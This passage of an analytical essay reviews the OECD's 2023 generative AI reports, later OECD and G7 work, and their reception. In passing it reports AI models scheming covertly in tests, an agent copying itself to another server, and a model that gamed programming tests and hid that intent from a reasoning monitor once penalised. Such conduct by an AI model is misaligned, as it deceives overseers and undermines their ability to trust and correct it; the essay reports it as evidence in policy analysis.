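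The report's proposed remedies are "solutions on a larger, more systemic scale". Griffiths lists regulation, ethics frameworks, technical standards, audits, and strategies for model release and access. These categories are broad, and the summaries don't link any of them to a particular step of the argument.

### How strong was the evidence?

The OECD acknowledges that the issue was "fiercely debated". Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argue in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* that emergence may be an artefact of measurement. They say abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models because researchers score answers in a way that gives little credit for partial progress.

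Suppose, for example, that a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is p¹⁰. If p rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1% to 11% and then to 60%. On a graph of fully correct answers, the model seems to acquire the ability abruptly, although its accuracy on each digit has improved steadily.

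This is a good reply to claims about sudden jumps, but a weaker one to the OECD, whose concern was behaviour that developers did not foresee. A tendency can grow gradually and still surprise people if nobody was measuring it. In practice, a user who needs all ten digits also cares whether the whole answer is correct.

Another objection is about power-seeking itself. Later experiments found that several leading models could scheme, meaning pursue goals covertly, in situations designed to bring this out. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares such work with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers relied on anecdotes and were too quick to see human traits in animals. The comparison is a useful warning against reading intentions into a striking transcript. But an agent that copies itself to another server has done so whatever we think of its inner life, and it is more useful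 to ask how often this happens outside a test. There was very little evidence on that in September 2023, so the OECD was right to present power-seeking as a possibility.

### From the roundtable to the 2024 futures report

The OECD's new Expert Group on AI Futures met for a roundtable in May 2023 and returned to some of the subjects missing from the April report. According to the OECD, participants said generative AI might need different treatment in critical infrastructure. A written contribution proposed that regulators make developers test for "dangerous capabilities and alignment", because a general-purpose model could acquire dangerous abilities by accident. Another suggestion was to borrow evidence standards from healthcare, so that developers would have to show that a model was beneficial and that they had limited its harms.

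The group's mandate was also firmer about AGI than the April report. In its 2023 concept note, the OECD wrote of a "broad consensus among experts" that governments should plan for AGI and reduce its risks well before anyone builds it. In April, the OECD had reported agreement only that AGI would have large effects.

Perset opened the group's meetings on 18 September 2023, the day the September report came out, and on 20 September. The OECD's 2024 summary describes a survey of 131 items (43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions). Experts scored each item from 0 to 10 for importance and for actionability, meaning how much like-minded governments could do about it. To build scenarios, OECD staff drew on items in the top fifth for importance and the top half for actionability. This filter is practical, but it could exclude a very serious risk that nobody knows how to reduce. Some members pointed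 out that a low actionability score shouldn't mean a low priority.

The experts also disagreed about what to work on. One thought debates about AI's broad effects on society should come before narrower debates about safety, while another saw safety work as a step towards governments being able to regulate at all. They agreed more on policy, and seemed to think that a complete ban on advanced AI would do harm but that controlled release might help. By the group's fifth meeting, which the OECD (2024) also summarised, a draft report was ready for members to comment on before the working party that had overseen the April report reviewed it.

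The result was the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, published on 14 November 2024. The OECD's *AI's potential futures* lists the report's ten priority risks as cyberattacks, manipulation and disinformation, races between developers, misaligned objectives, concentration of power, disasters in critical systems, surveillance, governments that can't keep up, opaque systems and inequality. Critical systems had been absent from the April report. The OECD wrote of "possible catastrophic consequences" from misaligned objectives, but its example, a program that screens job applicants and repeats past discrimination, was much milder.

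The ten policy priorities are more concrete than anything in the 2023 reports. The first four are for governments to clarify who is liable for harm, ban some uses, require developers to disclose how they built and tested their models, and make organisations manage risks throughout a system's life. The other six are to limit competitive races, fund safety research, prepare workers, strengthen civil society, prevent excessive concentration of power, and direct policies at particular benefits, such as better healthcare.

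Loss of control remained contentious. *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024), a chapter of the OECD's review of the digital economy, reported that some experts feared people could lose control of AGI, while others thought that the focus on a hypothetical technology distracted from nearer risks. According to the OECD's 2025 summary, the expert group met again on the day its report came out, and Perset gave the introduction. Daniel Faggella, head of the research company Emerj, took part. Emerj's *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge* reported that some participants were concerned about losing control of advanced AI, but most hesitated to treat it as a near-term priority. This is only one company's account, but it suggests that the agreement at the 2022 workshop depended partly on who attended.

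### The 2023 wording in 2026

Companies now sell agents that act, which largely answers the April report's question about whether models should. The OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* now describes agents as increasingly able to interact with physical and virtual environments. *Agentic AI* (2026), a policy paper from the French computing research institute Inria, describes systems that plan, carry out their plans and review the results, often while running continuously. "Passive question-answering" no longer describes the technology, but governments can still decide which actions need a person's approval and who is liable for mistakes.

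The evidence on reward hacking has also grown. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that, while training on programming tasks, found ways to pass the tests without solving the problems. Its written reasoning often revealed this intent, and a second model could detect it. When the researchers penalised such reasoning, the model learned to hide its intent but still took many of the shortcuts. This gives some support to the September report's concern about hidden behaviour, though taking a shortcut on a task is very different from seeking power. It also makes reward hacking seem like the April report's most important omission on long-term risk.

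Expert forecasts made since the April report differ by many years. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of AGI by 2028 at about 50% in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), the researcher Ege Erdil expected full automation of remote work, a somewhat different milestone, around 2045. Both dates fit the April report's "sometime during the 21st century", a range too wide to be of much use to a government deciding what to prepare for first.

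## Who used the reports, and what did critics say?

### How the OECD and Perset presented the work

The OECD introduced the April report with a blog post, *As language models and generative AI take the world by storm*, in the week the report came out. The post mostly repeats the executive summary. In the report, the OECD had contrasted models that act with "passive question-answering systems", but in the post it questioned the word "passive", because a system that only answers questions can still change people's opinions, give them bad medical advice or talk them into doing something. It added that language is "the primary means by which human political leaders and dictators affect the world".

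The post improves on the report here. Even if a person had to approve every email and purchase, a chatbot could still give dangerous advice to someone who then acted on it. But the post has a disclaimer that the opinions are solely its authors', so an official can't quote this point as the organisation's view.

Perset gave a lecture under her own name at Télécom Paris, a French engineering school, on 5 June 2023. Her slides, *Generative AI and language models* (2023), follow the April report closely in places, with the same ten Principles and some of the same national language projects. She also added material missing from that report, including intellectual property, which she listed under the Principle on data and computing power. She asked about rights in training data and who owns what a model produces, two questions the September report also covers.

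She also sorted governments' responses into four groups: voluntary codes, technical standards and risk frameworks, existing laws, and new laws written for AI. In the April report, the OECD had mainly distinguished countries that wanted one law for all sectors, such as Canada, from those that preferred to regulate sector by sector, such as the United Kingdom. Perset's grouping is more useful to an official because a government can use all four responses at once. The European Union, for example, had a data-protection task force examining ChatGPT while it was still negotiating its AI Act.

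The slides have a line about foresight and networked AI systems but nothing on AGI or power-seeking. Perset may have discussed those two subjects aloud, but there is no basis for attributing the September report's passages on them to her personally.

In September 2025 Kevin Werbach interviewed Perset, then acting head of the OECD's AI division, for his podcast *The Road to Accountable AI*. According to the show notes, she said it was difficult to reconcile national approaches while building common tools, including a framework for reporting AI incidents and more than 250 indicators of countries' progress with AI. She warned that countries without compatible safeguards could repeat one another's mistakes. The 2019 Principles and the Policy Observatory appear in the notes, but neither of the 2023 reports does.

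### The G7 and its own OECD report

The G7's digital ministers discussed generative AI in April 2023. In May, the G7 leaders told them to set up the Hiroshima AI process, a working group that would discuss governance, copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use by the end of the year. RTÉ reported at the time that the group would co-operate with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, another international body.

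The OECD wrote a third report for this process, *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). It came out on 7 September, eleven days before the report by Lorenz, Perset and Berryhill, and the two are easy to confuse. It gives the results of a questionnaire to G7 members and a short overview of how generative AI had developed over time and in different countries. The OECD called it a snapshot of trends in the first half of 2023 and wrote that it had helped structure the G7's discussions.

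The OECD's website is also unclear about which report was written for the G7. On its overview page about generative AI, the OECD writes that it produced a report in September 2023 "to inform discussions by G7 ministers". Next to this is a picture of the cover of Lorenz, Perset and Berryhill's report. The page describes a report on the uses, risks and possible future of generative AI, which fits theirs better than the questionnaire. Either the OECD meant the questionnaire and chose the wrong picture, or it wrote both reports with the G7 in mind. The two have separate entries elsewhere on the site.

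The G7's influence on the reports is easier to document than the reports' influence on the G7. According to Griffiths's summary, Lorenz, Perset and Berryhill mention the Hiroshima process as an example of governments taking action. On 30 October 2023 the G7 leaders told their ministers to speed up work on a policy framework, again with the OECD as a partner, and welcomed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI (G7, 2023). Their statement cites neither the April report nor the September one.

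In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring whether organisations applied the Hiroshima process's code of conduct, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The result was a reporting framework through which developers describe how they manage risks. It launched in February 2025, according to the OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The framework is a much more substantial contribution than a background paper, but it came from the code of conduct, and there is no evidence that either 2023 report led to it.

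### The revised Principles and the definition of AI

The OECD Council, in which all member governments sit, also updated the OECD's own definition of an AI system in November 2023, soon after the two reports. Sheehan and Perset (2024) presented the new wording in *AI governance and the role of the OECD*. It covers systems that work out how to generate "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The 2019 definition hadn't included "content", the most obvious output of a chatbot or an image generator. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses a very similar definition.

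In May 2024 ministers revised the Principles. They added references to misinformation and disinformation and to environmental sustainability, and asked for ways to override, repair or safely shut down systems that risk causing undue harm. The April report covers the first two subjects at length. It also describes the difficulty of constraining models, which is closely related to overriding them or shutting them down.

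The reports and the revised Principles are still linked mainly by timing. The Principles cite neither report, but this is weak evidence against influence because OECD recommendations normally cite other formal agreements rather than staff papers. The OECD prepared all these texts, so ideas could easily have passed between them. But by 2024 almost everyone working on AI policy was discussing disinformation and control, and ministers hardly needed to learn about either from the April report. The new definition has probably had more legal effect than both reports combined.

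### The incidents monitor

In the April report, the OECD announced that it was building a monitor to identify AI incidents from reputable press sources in real time. It wanted to provide evidence for debates about safety. The monitor now exists, and the OECD invites readers of its *Generative AI* page to use it. Perset's unit had already described its work on incidents at the October 2022 workshop, so the project predates the April report.

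Perset's Télécom Paris slides give two examples of what counts as an incident. In the United Kingdom, a traffic camera read the writing on a pedestrian's T-shirt as a number plate, and the owner of the matching car was fined. In China, a camera mistook a woman's picture on the side of a bus for a jaywalker. By the distinction Perset drew earlier in the lecture, neither system was generative AI, so the monitor's scope is much broader than the reports'.

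A monitor based on the press can only find what journalists write about. A chatbot that insults a celebrity will probably appear in it within hours, but a benefits office that wrongly rejects a thousand claims may not appear until somebody investigates. A rising count could also reflect growing press interest in AI, so the monitor is better for finding examples than measuring how common a harm is. The reporting framework that Perset discussed with Werbach could help if organisations report incidents that never reach the press.

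### Who cited and summarised the reports

*Analysis of the generative AI landscape in the European public sector* (Brizuela, Combetto and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the clearest example of use by an EU body. It lists the September report in its references. The centre does research and doesn't make law, so this shows that policy analysts read the report, but not that it changed a rule. The EC Library also includes both reports, and the G7 one, in a reading list it last updated in May 2025, along with publications from UNESCO, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. The list is alphabetical and reproduces the publishers' descriptions, so inclusion isn't an endorsement.

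National governments had less need to cite the April report to use it. OECD staff had consulted government officials while preparing it, and any influence through those consultations would leave little trace in published documents.

Academic use of the reports looks modest. EconPapers, an economics catalogue, listed five citations of the OECD's September report in April 2026. Its sister site IDEAS lists six, including the Joint Research Centre's study. The others include papers on medical imaging, on mineral prices and financial technology, and on using AI agents for economic research. Judging by those subjects, most probably cite the report as general background. IDEAS lists no citations of the OECD's April report. Both sites mainly cover economics and take their counts from the same project, so they will miss much of the work in law and computer science, where most readers of these reports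 are likely to be.

Other readers mostly summarised the reports. Griffiths's note for clients of the law firm Burges Salmon sets out the September report's findings without disputing any of them. A Beijing Normal University website on AI in education introduces the OECD report to teachers and researchers, and warns them not to treat a 2023 text as a guide to current rules.

The OECD itself also promoted the September report. Deputy director Audrey Plonk recommended its account of generative AI's effects and its advice to policy makers in *Towards an equitable global digital transformation* (2024), an interview with the Capgemini Research Institute for the consultancy's quarterly review. She described the technology as a supplement to human knowledge, "not a replacement". Both reports are less reassuring, since they discuss the possibility that AI will displace workers.

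### Trade unions

The Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC), which represents unions at the OECD, published a detailed response to the *Employment Outlook* in July 2023. TUAC (2023) called the *Outlook*'s analysis of the labour market balanced and argued that collective bargaining should play a central role in managing AI. The response suggests where unions would disagree with the two reports on generative AI, though it isn't about either of them.

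The OECD's remedy in the April report was to consult workers. They can comment on a new system, but the employer can then do as it likes. A collective agreement can bind the employer, for example to retrain staff before introducing the system. The report's acknowledgements name nobody from a trade union.

TUAC, business and civil society groups can also comment on drafts through the OECD's committees. This may be one reason they don't always argue with its papers in public.

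### Testing the likely objections

The published responses described here contain no sustained argument against either report, though critics may well have made one elsewhere. The objections that follow come from an assessment of the texts, mostly the April report, and not from a public dispute.

The most obvious objection is that the advice is too general to act on. The April report tells policy makers to encourage "rigorous quality control methodologies" and to include language models in national strategies, which few governments would oppose. It also has some more practical suggestions, such as that governments set minimum requirements for the systems they buy and that developers use PLOT4AI, a free library that covers 86 threats to privacy. Setting conditions on public purchases is a particularly good idea because a government can often do it without a new law. But the OECD gives it half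 a sentence and doesn't suggest what the requirements should be.

The OECD's defenders usually say that it informs governments and doesn't legislate for them. Its members were choosing very different approaches to regulation in 2023, and a staff paper that called for, say, licences for large models would have taken sides before governments had agreed on anything. That explains why the OECD didn't recommend one policy, but it could still have compared several. On liability, for instance, it reports an "ongoing" debate about who should be accountable for general-purpose systems. It could have set out what would happen if the law held the developer responsible, or the company that deploys the model.

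The OECD can make precise commitments by consensus. Perset's slides list a 15% minimum corporate tax among its agreements. Governments negotiated that figure over years, though, and no one could expect that of a working paper.

A second likely complaint is that the April report doesn't rank the risks. It follows the order of the Principles, so carbon emissions come before disinformation, and disinformation before malicious software. The executive summary does describe large-scale disinformation as "particularly challenging", and one heading in the policy chapter says that safety should be "prioritised". But the text below that heading only describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot trained with human feedback and simple rules against harmful advice. It doesn't say what safety should come before, or which safety problem to work on first.

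Ranking the harms would have required evidence of how often each occurred and how serious it was, and there was little in early 2023. The OECD could still have asked experts for their judgement, as it did for its November 2024 report on AI's possible futures, so this objection seems fair, though more so for a minister with a limited budget than for an official who wants an overview.

The April report's sources also vary in quality. Its 128 numbered references include five posts on the blogging site Medium, an article on LinkedIn and a notebook from Kaggle, a site for data scientists. Most of these do little harm. For example, the report cites the LinkedIn article for definitions of language-processing terms, and it cites the notebook alongside the original research paper to explain the transformer. More seriously, the OECD attributes a cost of USD 4.6 million for training GPT-3 to "a 2020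 study", but the reference is an article on the technology blog TechTalks. The weak source for the claim about parameters and bias also matters, because an official could act on that claim.

Blogs and company pages were sometimes the only sources for systems released a few weeks earlier, but readers can at least check those sources. The passages that match the workshop notes are a bigger problem because they have no source.

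Critics could say that the April report includes too little on long-term risk, since the OECD had heard much more at its own workshop than it printed. Someone who thinks power-seeking is speculative could say that the September report gives it too much attention. But in its summary, the OECD presents power-seeking as a contested possibility, in one of five subject areas, which seems a reasonable amount of space for a risk that was uncertain but potentially very serious.
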